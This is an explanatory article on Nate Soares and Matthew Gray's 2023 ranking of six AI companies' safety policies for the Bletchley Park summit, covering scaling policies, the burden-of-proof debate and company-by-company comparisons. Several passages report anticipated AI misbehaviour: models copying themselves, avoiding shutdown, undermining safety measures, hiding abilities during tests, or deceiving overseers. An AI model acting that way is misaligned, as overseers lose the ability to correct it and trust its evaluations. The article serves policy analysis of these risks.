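# Nate Soares's 2023 ranking of AI companies' safety policies for the Bletchley Park summit

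## What the UK government asked and who answered

On 31 October 2023, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. It reviews the safety policies that leading AI companies had written at the British government's request. Soares ranked six companies, with Anthropic first and Meta last, and added in a footnote that he would give all of them an F.

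The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. The six companies were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI; Amazon; and Meta, which owns Facebook.

### Soares, Gray and MIRI

MIRI, founded in 2000, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Soares was a software engineer at Google before joining. MIRI credits him on its *Our Team* page as the main author of most of its "agent foundations" agenda, a programme of theoretical work on reasoning and goals. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Soares, previously executive director, had become president and that Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares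 stayed on the board and kept a central role in setting strategy.

Matthew Gray contributed a second ranking and most of the comments on individual companies. MIRI's list of its writings describes the post as a review by both men, but gives the number of companies as seven instead of six. Gray had written for MIRI's blog in earlier years and posts online as Vaniver. His undated profile, *User:Vaniver*, describes him as a writer at MIRI and a former data scientist. He ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two companies, and had disclosed ties to both in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*, an assessment of Anthropic's policy that he published on 28 October, three days before the review. He wrote that a housemate and several friends worked at Anthropic, and that he and his spouse held OpenAI units, a financial stake in that company, though they were financially secure without them.

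In the copy on the web forum LessWrong, titled *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Soares thanked his colleague Rob Bensinger for assembling the post from Soares's draft and for rephrasing and extending it in places.

Understanding the grades requires knowing MIRI's bleak view of the danger. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), prepared for a US Senate forum five weeks after the summit, argues that developers will probably soon build systems that outdo people at most mental work. Because developers grow these systems by training more than they design them, Bourgon argued, nobody understands why a system does what it does. People who don't understand a system can't reliably make it pursue the goals they intend, and if it is also more intelligent than they are, they will lose control of it. He gave human extinction as the most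 likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving that problem. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed such a threat, and he considered the problem solvable in principle, perhaps over generations. Someone who holds this view will ask whether a safety policy would stop a company in time.

### From the request to the summit

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wrote to the companies in September 2023 and asked them to describe their safety practices. On 26 October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the risks of AI and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The next day, the companies published their answers, and the government released its own paper on what such policies might contain. The summit followed on 1 and 2 November.

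In its 27 October press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government named six companies that had answered. Its web page collecting the policies, which also summarises the request, lists a seventh, Inflection, a start-up building a "personal AI" meant to act as companion, teacher and coach. Soares named all seven as having received the request, but explained that Inflection was a late addition and that he and Gray would not review its policy.

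Gray did read it soon afterwards, and gave his opinion in a comment under the LessWrong copy. He thought Inflection's answer included the right things about security and testing its models, but he worried about the product. An AI built to understand human psychology and change people's minds seemed to him especially likely to deceive the people overseeing it, and he found no sign that Inflection was working on that risk. He did not place the company in the ranking.

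At the summit, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about frontier AI, and the participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The companies' safety policies answered a government request from September and came out on the same day as the government's own paper, though ministers told Parliament a week later that seven companies had published policies in response to that paper (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The government had consulted companies while drafting the paper, so they may have known what to expect. But they may have written their policies without seeing the finished text, which matters when grading the policies against it.

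### The nine areas

The government asked about nine areas of safety practice:

1. Responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance which dangers to look for as models become more capable, and what to do on finding one, up to and including a pause.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: measuring what a model can do, and attacking it to see what harm it could cause.
3. Model reporting and information sharing: telling governments, users and other developers about models, incidents and internal procedures.
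4. Security controls, including securing model weights: keeping outsiders from stealing the model or the data around it.
5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities: giving outsiders a way to report flaws, much as software firms pay "bug bounties".
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material: watermarks and similar marks that show whether AI made or altered a piece of content.
7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI: carrying out safety research, sharing it, and working with outside researchers.
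8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse: watching for harmful uses of a released model and preparing for the worst of them.
9. Data input controls and audits: checking training data and removing material likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

Areas 2 to 7 repeat commitments that many of the companies had made in a July 2023 agreement with the US government. Capability scaling was a newer idea, and the UK government presented the last two areas as further measures that would probably be needed to manage the risk.

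Google DeepMind (2023), however, opened its answer by recalling a request about seven areas. Capability scaling and the six July commitments make seven, so the government may have added misuse and data controls after the first letter went out. DeepMind covered those two subjects as well, so the difference left no gap for a reviewer to mark down. Its answer has eight safety headings, which together cover all nine areas because one heading combines the reporting of vulnerabilities with the monitoring of misuse. A ninth heading, "AI for Good", matches nothing on the government's list.

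### The government's paper

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published alongside the companies' answers, has a chapter of suggested practices for each area. Some companies already followed some of these practices, and academics and campaigners had proposed others. The paper describes them as "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge, and warns that a few might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. It was not binding and recommended no particular combination, leaving each company to judge which practices suited its models.

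So a company could skip an item without breaking any rule. The paper was also meant to help readers of the companies' policies see "what good policy might look like", which encouraged people to use it as a marking scheme. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues did so in *AI Safety Policies*, counting 42 practices in the paper and giving each company a percentage. Soares instead assessed whether the policies were any good.

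The term "red teaming" comes from the list and recurs throughout the argument over the rankings. It means testing a system by attacking it or by trying to make it do harm. A red team might spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or trying to break into the servers that run it. The government suggested that companies hire outside red teams, since a company has reasons to test its own product less rigorously.

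Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it, and train away its safeguards. The government worried that someone might steal a model before its developer had applied important safeguards. Some companies publish their weights deliberately. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can see and restrict how customers use the model, and can withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. In a passage that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted, the government observed that developers who publish their models lose most of those options. Meta was the strongest advocate of publishing among the six companies.

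### How a scaling policy works

The top of Soares's ranking depended on the first area, capability scaling. Under this approach, a company tests its models for particular dangerous abilities and sets a threshold in advance, a test result that would count as too dangerous under its present precautions. It commits to having certain safeguards in place before it continues training or releases a model past that threshold, and to stopping until they are ready. The government suggested setting the thresholds low, so that a company would not overshoot the dangerous point between tests, and making them specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

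Such policies were about a month old. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023. That was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that could not happen without it. It considered two causes of such a disaster, people misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, and a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions. Anthropic's answer to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, highlighted the company's commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

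Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels used to set laboratory precautions for different germs. In Vaniver's summary, ASL-1 covers earlier generations of models and ASL-2 covers the models of 2023, including Claude. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophe or can act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but had promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

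Suppose Anthropic is training a larger Claude. It periodically tests whether the model could help terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack, or copy itself onto the internet and keep running there. While the results stay below the threshold, training continues with ASL-2 precautions. If a result exceeds it, Anthropic must pause training until it has brought its security up to the ASL-3 standard and published its definition of ASL-4. A company that has already done this work need not pause. Defenders of the policy like that it rewards preparation. Critics commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that requirements Anthropic was confident of meeting would ever constrain it.

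Gray approved of much in the RSP, including a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause, and the naming of one person responsible for seeing that it kept its commitments. But the policy depends on tests, and he pointed out that a test can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. He also objected that nobody knows a new model's level until the tests are done, so a laboratory with ASL-2 security may already have an ASL-3 model that a thief could take. The government conceded part of this in its paper. It thought any fixed set of tests was unlikely to detect every risk reliably, and it advised companies to draw on expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well.

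OpenAI had announced a policy of the same kind but had not yet written it. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a new team under Aleksander Madry that would develop a Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP) and track four groups of dangers: personalised persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that replicate and adapt on their own. OpenAI told the government that it deliberately avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger, so a policy tied to size could miss the increase in capability.

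OpenAI published the document as the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, seven weeks after Soares's post. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a scheme in which OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after applying safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not reduce the risk below critical. Soares and Gray had none of this information when they compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

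Of the other four companies, Google DeepMind described a process it was still exploring. It would place a model in a risk category before training by comparing it with earlier models, watch for unexpected jumps during training, and let an expert committee decide afterwards whether to relax the precautions. Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unwritten policy, and Amazon and Meta had published no scaling policy either. The government's press release had described capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action", but by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' count, one of the six had published a policy for doing it.

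## What Soares thought of the request itself

Soares thought most of what the government had asked for was fine, but that the list left out some important things and its first item was based on a mistake. He thought getting companies to write safety policies was useful, but less urgent than several other steps a government could take. In the version of the post on the MIRI website, he quotes the government's one-sentence description of each area and gives his opinion beneath it.

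### Verdicts on the nine areas

Soares was most positive about companies reporting to governments on their models, which he called clearly good. He also liked marks that identify AI-generated material. The government wanted them to help prevent deceptive content, but he cared more about tracking down people who break the rules, because a government that can find everyone building AI and check that they take basic precautions could use the same ability on bigger problems later.

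Soares thought evaluations were harmless at worst and sometimes useful, but he wanted to know what would happen when a test showed danger. He also thought red teaming was reasonable, provided the testers had enough privacy to do it properly. He thought it would be central if researchers were in a position to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, but that they mostly weren't. For now, he thought both kinds of testing were mainly valuable for making it obvious sooner that AI development has to stop, and perhaps for slowing the race a little in the meantime.

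On security, he supported protecting model weights from thieves and wanted the government to go further and say that companies can't keep publishing weights indefinitely. He expected that at some point, "possibly in a few decades, possibly next year", models would be so capable that publishing them would effectively guarantee human extinction. He thought publishing did more harm than good even in 2023, because it brings in more competitors, which makes a race harder to slow. It also leaves a public trail of results, so if one laboratory finds something dangerous and keeps it secret, others can follow the trail to the same discovery. And it gets researchers into the habit of sharing ideas without thinking about long-term consequences. The UK Government took a more mixed view in its paper, where it said the benefits to researchers, including those working on safety, may sometimes outweigh the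 risk.

Soares saw little value in three of the areas. He said that letting outsiders report vulnerabilities "doesn't hurt". He thought monitoring for misuse was nice to have, but doubted it would do much against the risk of extinction. Checking training data was fine but minor, and he didn't expect it to matter for long. These verdicts make sense given MIRI's fear of AI systems that their own developers can't control, since a bug bounty may stop a data leak but does little about such a system.

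He was less happy with the request for research to "identify and address the emerging risks", and objected to both verbs. People had long speculated about the risks of AI, he wrote, and more speculation would mostly add noise. "Address" suggested to him a lab that monitors its language models for risky behaviour, fixes what it finds and carries on. Soares thought it quite likely that the whole modern approach to building AI can't be extended safely to superintelligence, and that people would need very different and more transparent methods. He would have preferred the government to ask for "technical AI alignment research", a phrase that leaves researchers freer to conclude that an entire line of development should be abandoned. He said this criticism of the request's wording didn't necessarily apply to the companies' answers.

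### The argument against scaling by default

His main objection was to "responsible capability scaling". He wrote that no responsible scaling of frontier AI was possible at the time, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable level of risk.
2. Companies build stronger systems by default, and even the most conscientious give only vague conditions under which they would stop.
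3. So the default should be the other way round. A company should hold its models and computing resources where they are unless it really needs to go further, and should say in advance what would count as needing to.

Soares still thought it was good for companies to start naming conditions for a pause. He called the existing arrangement "a clear recipe for disaster", but considered it a more dignified disaster than one in which companies never admit there is a problem.

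The second premise is hard to dispute, at least as a description of how these policies work. A developer keeps building until a test result crosses one of its thresholds. People can still disagree about how vague Anthropic's conditions were.

Soares's argument depends mostly on the first premise, which people who shared many of his worries rejected. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, defended scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought the risk at the time was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting as the risk grew. He agreed that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would be safer, provided it also covered hardware. But he expected it to be politically difficult and costly, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

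Christiano and Soares were closer on what voluntary policies can achieve. Christiano didn't think they could replace regulation or international cooperation. METR, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), likewise expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and described scaling policies as a first step that safety-minded laboratories could take on their own. Christiano and Soares differed over whether anyone would see the danger coming. If tests give enough warning, a company can keep going and stop in time. Without that warning, each step is risky and the sensible default is not to proceed.

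The first premise supports a stronger conclusion than the third step. If every advance carries unacceptable risk, a company's need to advance doesn't make it acceptable. Soares seems to have offered the reversed default as an improvement on current practice, and he says elsewhere in the post that the real target should be an indefinite pause. He also left the list of needs blank, so a company could fill it with reasons that are easy to find, such as a competitor's latest model.

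### Who has to prove what

Daniel Kokotajlo quoted the passage about the reversed default in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post and enthusiastically endorsed it. Lawfare describes him as a former OpenAI researcher and executive director of the AI Futures Project. He wrote that he had been saying for some time that the burden of proof needed to shift, and that he was still somewhat hopeful the regulatory push then under way would shift it.

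Soares had proposed something slightly different. Under a burden-of-proof rule, a company may train a stronger model once it has shown that the model is safe, whether or not anyone needs it. Soares's sentence would let a company go ahead because it needs to, and doesn't mention proof of safety. But both would make not training stronger models the default, and commenters mostly discussed Kokotajlo's version.

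*Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fuller case for that version. If AI goes badly, humanity could be destroyed or permanently lose control of its future, whereas caution would delay safe AI by years or decades. Tests may also miss the danger, especially if a model has reasons to hide what it can do. Outside auditors will probably have less money, expertise and access than the companies they audit, so it makes little sense to let a product through whenever they find nothing.

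Soares compares this with medicines. The manufacturer of a new drug has to do the research, report the risks and wait for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, with several phases of testing along the way. The agency doesn't send out auditors to prove that the drug is dangerous. Soares didn't put the odds above 50% that America would adopt such a system for AI and run it well.

One commenter under the LessWrong copy feared that governments might use scaling policies as a model and write laws that let companies keep scaling until auditors show clear signs of danger. The commenter wanted METR, then called ARC Evals, to say publicly that developers must provide positive evidence of safety, and that finding no dangerous abilities in a test isn't enough.

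Another commenter agreed that putting the burden on scaling was safer and probably right, but said that evidence that a larger model is safe might come only from building larger models, which the rule would forbid until the evidence existed. The commenter would have preferred a better way of evaluating risk over simply switching the burden.

The drug comparison offers a partial answer, because a manufacturer can learn something about a drug's safety from a small trial before selling it to millions of people. The UK Government suggested something similar for AI in its chapter on reporting. It advised developers to give the authorities details of a model before a large training run and to justify why the run doesn't impose unacceptable risk, using evidence from smaller models, among other things. That puts at least some of the burden on the company, though only as a voluntary practice, and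 Soares gave the government no specific credit for it.

Studying small models can't settle the matter, though, because a dangerous ability may first appear in a large one. The government also observed that people often discover what a system can do only after millions have used it. *Shifting the burden of proof* suggests that developers might instead have to understand how a model makes its decisions, but says that nobody yet has a concrete standard for what would be enough.

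Soares himself considered a rule of that kind, which would require companies to show rigorously that they understood a model's workings before they scaled it up. He mostly decided against it because he doubted that a regulator could run it and didn't want it to get in the way of a complete halt.

### What governments should do first

Soares listed five measures, "off the top of my head", that he thought mattered more than company policies:

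1. Set thresholds for how much computing power laboratories may use, and more generally for how capable their models may be.
2. Centralise and monitor chips.
3. Halt the development of better chips indefinitely.
4. Set up independent assessments of risk.
5. Have a well-developed plan for what to do at the brink.

He didn't explain the first three, but they complement each other. A limit on computing power works only if somebody knows where the chips are. It also gets harder to enforce as chips improve, because a developer needs fewer of them to do the same amount of computing.

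The fifth measure deals with a case that scaling policies mostly leave unresolved, in which the tests work and the leading laboratories stop because they find that they can't proceed safely. If small research groups are not far behind, stopping the leaders delays development only a little. Soares asked what governments would do if nobody could fix the problem until long after the technology had become cheap and widespread. Christiano was more hopeful about a long delay. In the discussion of his own post, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that, if the risk were understood well enough, the world could hold off on AI development for many years, long enough for other technologies or new institutions to change the situation.

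Soares left alignment research out of the five, which is surprising given his complaint about the government's wording. He doubted that companies or regulators could tell real progress in the field from apparent progress. He would rather have funded other routes to greater intelligence, such as making people smarter or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. An indefinite pause would give those routes time to work.

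### Actuaries for extinction

As his fourth measure, Soares wanted an independent panel of actuaries to assess the risks from each major laboratory separately from the value of its products. Actuaries estimate the likelihood and size of losses so that insurers know what to charge. The panel would have to take extinction seriously and count the loss of humanity's long-term future as well as present lives. Its findings would help decide whether a laboratory could continue.

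In principle, he added, they would also set an "insurance premium" that the company would pay immediately to everyone on Earth it put at risk. Unlike an ordinary insurance payout, this payment could not wait until after the loss, because nobody would survive an extinction to collect it.

To illustrate how such a premium might work, with figures that are not Soares's, suppose the panel estimates a 1% chance that a company's next model will kill all 8 billion people, and values each life at $1 million. The expected loss is 80 million lives, or $80 trillion. No company could pay that, so the premium would act as a ban. If the panel put the chance at one in a million, the premium would fall to $8 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

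Soares noted that paying only the living is flawed because they might accept a modest sum today in exchange for a risk that falls mostly on people not yet born. To get the incentives right, someone would also have to hold money on behalf of those possible future people.

One objection is that actuaries would have nothing to work from. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but human extinction caused by AI would have no precedent. Engineers can assess the risk of a serious nuclear accident without relying on past disasters, but only because they understand the plant well enough to work out how each part could fail and how the failures could combine. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, an essay critical of such policies, compares a nuclear power plant with GPT-5, then a future OpenAI model, and finds far more uncertainty about GPT-5.

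So the objection holds against the premium, at least as a precise price. The two premiums in the example differ by a factor of ten thousand, and with no data to choose between them, the answer would depend on whom the government appointed. Soares wanted people who were "up to the task of appreciating" the danger of extinction, and a sceptic could fairly reply that selecting such people partly decides the answer in advance.

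The objection is weaker against the panel itself. Soares wanted a shared estimate so that the public wouldn't have to rely on each company's assurance that it was being careful enough. A panel with no stake in the companies could publish a range of estimates and explain its disagreements. Even a very wide range would be informative, since *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* treats "we don't know" as a failure of risk management, and on that view ignorance counts against the company.

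Soares called independent risk assessment "glaringly missing" from the government's request. That is true of the one-sentence descriptions he quoted, but only partly true of the longer paper, in which the UK Government recommended independent audits of scaling policies and outside testing of models, especially before release. It wanted testers to have enough time, access to versions of a model without its safeguards, and freedom to discuss most of their results. It also advised structuring testers' relationships with companies to limit conflicts of interest.

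But this still fell short of what Soares wanted, because nobody independent would estimate how much danger a company as a whole posed to everyone else. The outside testers would examine particular models, and the auditors would check that the company was following its own policy. The company would do the overall risk assessment itself, and the government advised it to consider the model's potential benefits, which Soares wanted his actuaries to leave out.

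### Where the measures stand in 2026

Governments have since written computing thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework.

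A company that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties but may keep going, so these laws do little to change the default that Soares objected to. The laws could become stricter, but a speaker in the online dialogue *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* thought that a regulator takes decades, and sometimes needs a disaster or two, to move from requiring paperwork to making something effectively illegal. No government has halted the development of better chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have written a plan for the brink from outside government, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

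Independent assessment has progressed more. METR has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, has also tested models from both companies.

Outside testers can check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust, which was one thing Soares wanted. But they depend on the companies for access, and they test particular models. His panel would have estimated the overall risk each company posed, and that estimate would have helped determine whether the company could continue and what it owed the public.

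Soares has since taken his case for a halt to a much larger audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They suggested a very low limit on unmonitored computing power: anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 would have to keep them under international supervision.

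## How Soares and Gray ranked the six companies

The companies had published their policies only four days before Soares's post appeared. In the version on the MIRI website, he says he based his verdict on a skim of the policies and filled some of the gaps with what he already knew about the companies. Gray read the policies more closely, wrote a short description of each company and gave his own ranking.

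Soares and Gray drew on knowledge from outside the documents, so they were partly grading the companies themselves. They gave no scores and no weights for the nine areas, so a reader can check their reasons but can't recalculate the ranking.

### Two bars

Soares measured the policies against a high bar and a much lower one. No company met the high bar, which he called a "basic sanity / minimal adequacy" threshold. He thought all six policies implied imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation, so he would have given every company an F, though some would get a much higher F than others.

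Soares considered any technical work towards smarter-than-human AI unacceptably risky, so a company that planned to continue such work could hardly have passed, however good its safeguards. The F therefore reflects his opinion of the whole industry, and only the ranking distinguishes the companies.

The lower bar was "making lip service to many of the right high-level ideals and priorities". A company could meet it by naming the right dangers and aims, even without a credible plan. Soares thought Anthropic and OpenAI met it, Microsoft came close or perhaps just met it, and DeepMind fell short. He didn't mention Amazon or Meta in this comparison, but he ranked both below DeepMind and presumably thought they fell short too.

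### The two orders

In the notation of the post, > means better, >> means far better and ≈ means about equal:

- Soares: Anthropic > OpenAI >> DeepMind > Microsoft >> Amazon >> Meta
- Gray: OpenAI ≈ Anthropic >> DeepMind >> Microsoft > Amazon >> Meta

Soares and Gray ranked the six companies in the same order, except that Soares slightly preferred Anthropic to OpenAI and Gray rated them equal. Their only other disagreement was about how far Microsoft was from the companies on either side. Soares put it just behind DeepMind and far ahead of Amazon, while Gray put it far behind DeepMind and just ahead of Amazon.

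This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Soares and Gray were colleagues who discussed the policies with each other. Soares ranked Microsoft above DeepMind until Gray talked him out of it.

### Security and safe deployment

Gray thought the policies were largely about security and safe deployment, which take different skills. Security means making it hard for outsiders to steal data, such as model weights, from a company's servers. Safe deployment means not releasing a model that goes rogue and not helping a malicious customer cause a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to him the most serious about safe deployment, but he doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. He didn't know whether Amazon's AI teams were as secure as the rest of the company.

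Both rankings make sense only if safe deployment counts for more than security. On security alone, Amazon would rank near the top instead of fifth, and Anthropic would have a weak claim to first place. Neither Soares nor Gray stated this weighting, but it fits MIRI's fear of AI that its own developers can't control.

### Anthropic

Soares ranked Anthropic first mainly because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously in its RSP than OpenAI did in its plans. He acknowledged that he might have missed some of OpenAI's seriousness.

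Anthropic included early thoughts on ASL-4 in the RSP. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The model might also greatly help a malicious AI programme, or become the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks. Anthropic thought that holding such a model would require better security than the strongest technology companies had, and an "affirmative case" that the model wouldn't try to undermine the company's safety measures. It also recognised that a model might hide its abilities during a test. These concerns are close to MIRI's, so Soares had grounds for his preference.

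But his evidence came from the RSP. In its answer to the government, Anthropic wrote only one sentence about ASL-4, saying it was too far from present systems to define. Even in the RSP, the company warned that its guesses about ASL-4 would probably look little like the final version. Soares credited Anthropic only with giving ASL-4 "more lip service".

Gray called Anthropic "aspirational about security", which is fair. Anthropic's answer on security, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is three short paragraphs long. In it, the company described itself as a consistent advocate of stronger security at AI laboratories and referred readers to a blog post for its practices. It was more specific in the RSP, where it promised to restrict access to model weights to staff who needed them, and to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely before it trained an ASL-3 model. Much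 of this was still a plan, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft had many years of practice.

According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), the company sent its nine answers to the government in a letter dated 5 October, 22 days before the government published its own paper. Anthropic, at least, therefore wrote its answers without the finished text.

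### OpenAI

Gray thought OpenAI's answer was about as good as Anthropic's. He and Soares both expected the comparison to depend on how OpenAI's RDP turned out. Later copies of OpenAI's answer call this policy the Preparedness Framework, but Soares quoted the original name.

OpenAI's answer on research impressed Gray. OpenAI (2023) wrote that its methods for aligning AI relied on human supervision and would fail for superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. It aimed to solve this problem within four years. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would build an automated alignment researcher of nearly human ability, then use a large amount of computing power to scale up that work. OpenAI planned to give the project 20% of the computing power it had secured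 by June 2023.

Gray considered OpenAI's four-year plan "wildly unrealistic". But he greatly appreciated that the company had acknowledged the problem and risked predicting what solving it would take. He wanted other companies to publish plans that could also turn out wrong. He called OpenAI's answer "the real deal" and found it a surprisingly good response to the part of the government's request whose wording had bothered Soares.

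OpenAI has at least as strong a claim to first place as Anthropic if companies are judged by how seriously they take the worst dangers, which was Soares's reason for preferring Anthropic. Anthropic imagined an ASL-4 model as better than the best humans in some important areas but not in all. OpenAI wrote about systems much smarter than humans overall and admitted that it didn't know how to align them. Anthropic's real advantage was that it had published conditions for pausing, and OpenAI had not.

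OpenAI also reported its test results, including some unwelcome ones. Before it released GPT-4, outside experts examined whether the model could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found that access to GPT-4 wasn't enough by itself to develop them, but it made research faster than traditional search engines, in some cases by several hours. The Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it.

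Gray rated OpenAI "decent on security". The company wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, and that outside auditors checked its security programme. It gave far less detail than Amazon or Google DeepMind.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above DeepMind. To him, DeepMind seemed to be turning the discussion towards short-term concerns about bias, while Microsoft seemed, on a skim, to be "throwing up less smoke and mirrors".

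Gray disagreed, and thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas. He conceded that DeepMind often appealed to Google's long experience and trustworthiness, and that it mentioned bias as part of Google's record. But he didn't think DeepMind was using bias to avoid a harder subject. DeepMind's passage on bug bounties listed "misaligned or biassed behaviour" among the problems that outsiders might report, then gave the example of an AI system helping a user assemble a bioweapon.

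Gray wrote that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. He concluded that Microsoft wanted to obey the law and keep hackers out of its servers, whereas DeepMind had considered that someone might use its product to help kill people. This persuaded Soares to move DeepMind slightly above Microsoft.

Gray was slightly wrong about the text. Microsoft (2023) mentioned biosecurity once, listing it with cybersecurity among the subjects to be covered by independent experts hired to red-team new and highly capable models that Microsoft might train itself. The error hardly weakens his argument, because Microsoft was describing future tests of models that it might never build. Google DeepMind named biosecurity as one of four current priorities for its new tests. It also warned that future AI systems might help develop biological or chemical weapons, or cause unintended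 harm through alignment failures.

A better defence of Microsoft is that it relied on OpenAI for frontier models and told readers that the two companies' answers "should be read together". OpenAI covered biological and nuclear weapons at length, so Microsoft had less reason to do so. The two companies also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed the most capable models before release, although OpenAI acknowledged that the board didn't decide whether to train them. Still, OpenAI deserves most of the credit for the testing, and Gray's description of Microsoft as "along for the ride with OpenAI" seems accurate.

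Gray's claim about all nine areas is harder to defend, partly because of his own complaint about DeepMind. In its section on monitoring for misuse, Google DeepMind discussed AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. It had tracked how researchers used the system, and reported that more than a million people had accessed the database of predictions, potentially saving trillions of dollars. Gray objected that the company was listing benefits. DeepMind didn't say whether it had checked for users working on proteins that could hurt people. He thought it reasonable to weigh benefits against risks, but considered DeepMind's answer a subtle change of subject.

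He was right about the AlphaFold passage, but it was only part of DeepMind's answer. The company had consulted outside experts about risks when it released the AlphaFold database, and it used software and human reviewers to enforce its rules on Bard, Google's chatbot. Microsoft's answer on misuse was arguably better, because it gave a more direct example of monitoring, a system that looked for recurring abuse by customers using OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

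Microsoft supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for the most capable models, which neither Soares nor Gray mentioned. A licensing regulator can refuse licences, so this proposal was closer to what Soares wanted from governments than most of what the companies wrote, and it might have counted in Microsoft's favour.

The published post doesn't fully reflect Soares's change of mind. He ranks DeepMind above Microsoft, but a few lines later he writes that Microsoft comes close to the lip-service bar or narrowly meets it, while DeepMind "lands squarely" in the territory of "low-content corporate platitudes". The later passage probably survived from the earlier draft. Soares had since been persuaded that DeepMind was thinking about catastrophes and Microsoft mostly wasn't, which should have helped DeepMind on a test of ideals and priorities. The two judgements could still be consistent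 if Microsoft professed better ideals, perhaps because of its ties to OpenAI, as Soares suggested, but had the worse policy overall.

### Amazon

Soares thought Amazon's policy was far worse than Microsoft's, while Gray thought it was only modestly worse. Gray described Amazon as an experienced technology company that wants to sell products and takes security seriously.

Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a long and specific answer on security. It said that no engineer could add code without another engineer inspecting it, and that the company's security team tried to break into each new product before launch. Staff who didn't normally work in a data centre had to justify each request to enter one, and could enter only the part they needed for a limited time. Former law enforcement officers investigated possible wrongdoing by employees.

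Amazon offered much less on capability scaling. It reprinted the government's request for the conditions under which a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying a model or, where appropriate, developing it, but it gave none. It replied that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as access to the internet, then listed questions that researchers still had to answer, including how to define a "capability".

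That may have been a reasonable assessment of Titan, but it didn't cover what Amazon would do with a more dangerous model. Amazon's examples of AI research were mostly about fairness, bias and privacy, which have little to do with the loss of control that worried MIRI. Gray's smaller gap between Amazon and Microsoft seems right if one ignores what Microsoft borrowed from OpenAI.

### Meta

Both men put Meta last by a wide margin. Soares gave no specific reason, but he argued earlier in the post that publishing model weights does more harm than good. Gray wrote that Meta "believes in open source" and was "fighting the brief at several points", meaning that it disputed the assumptions behind the government's questions.

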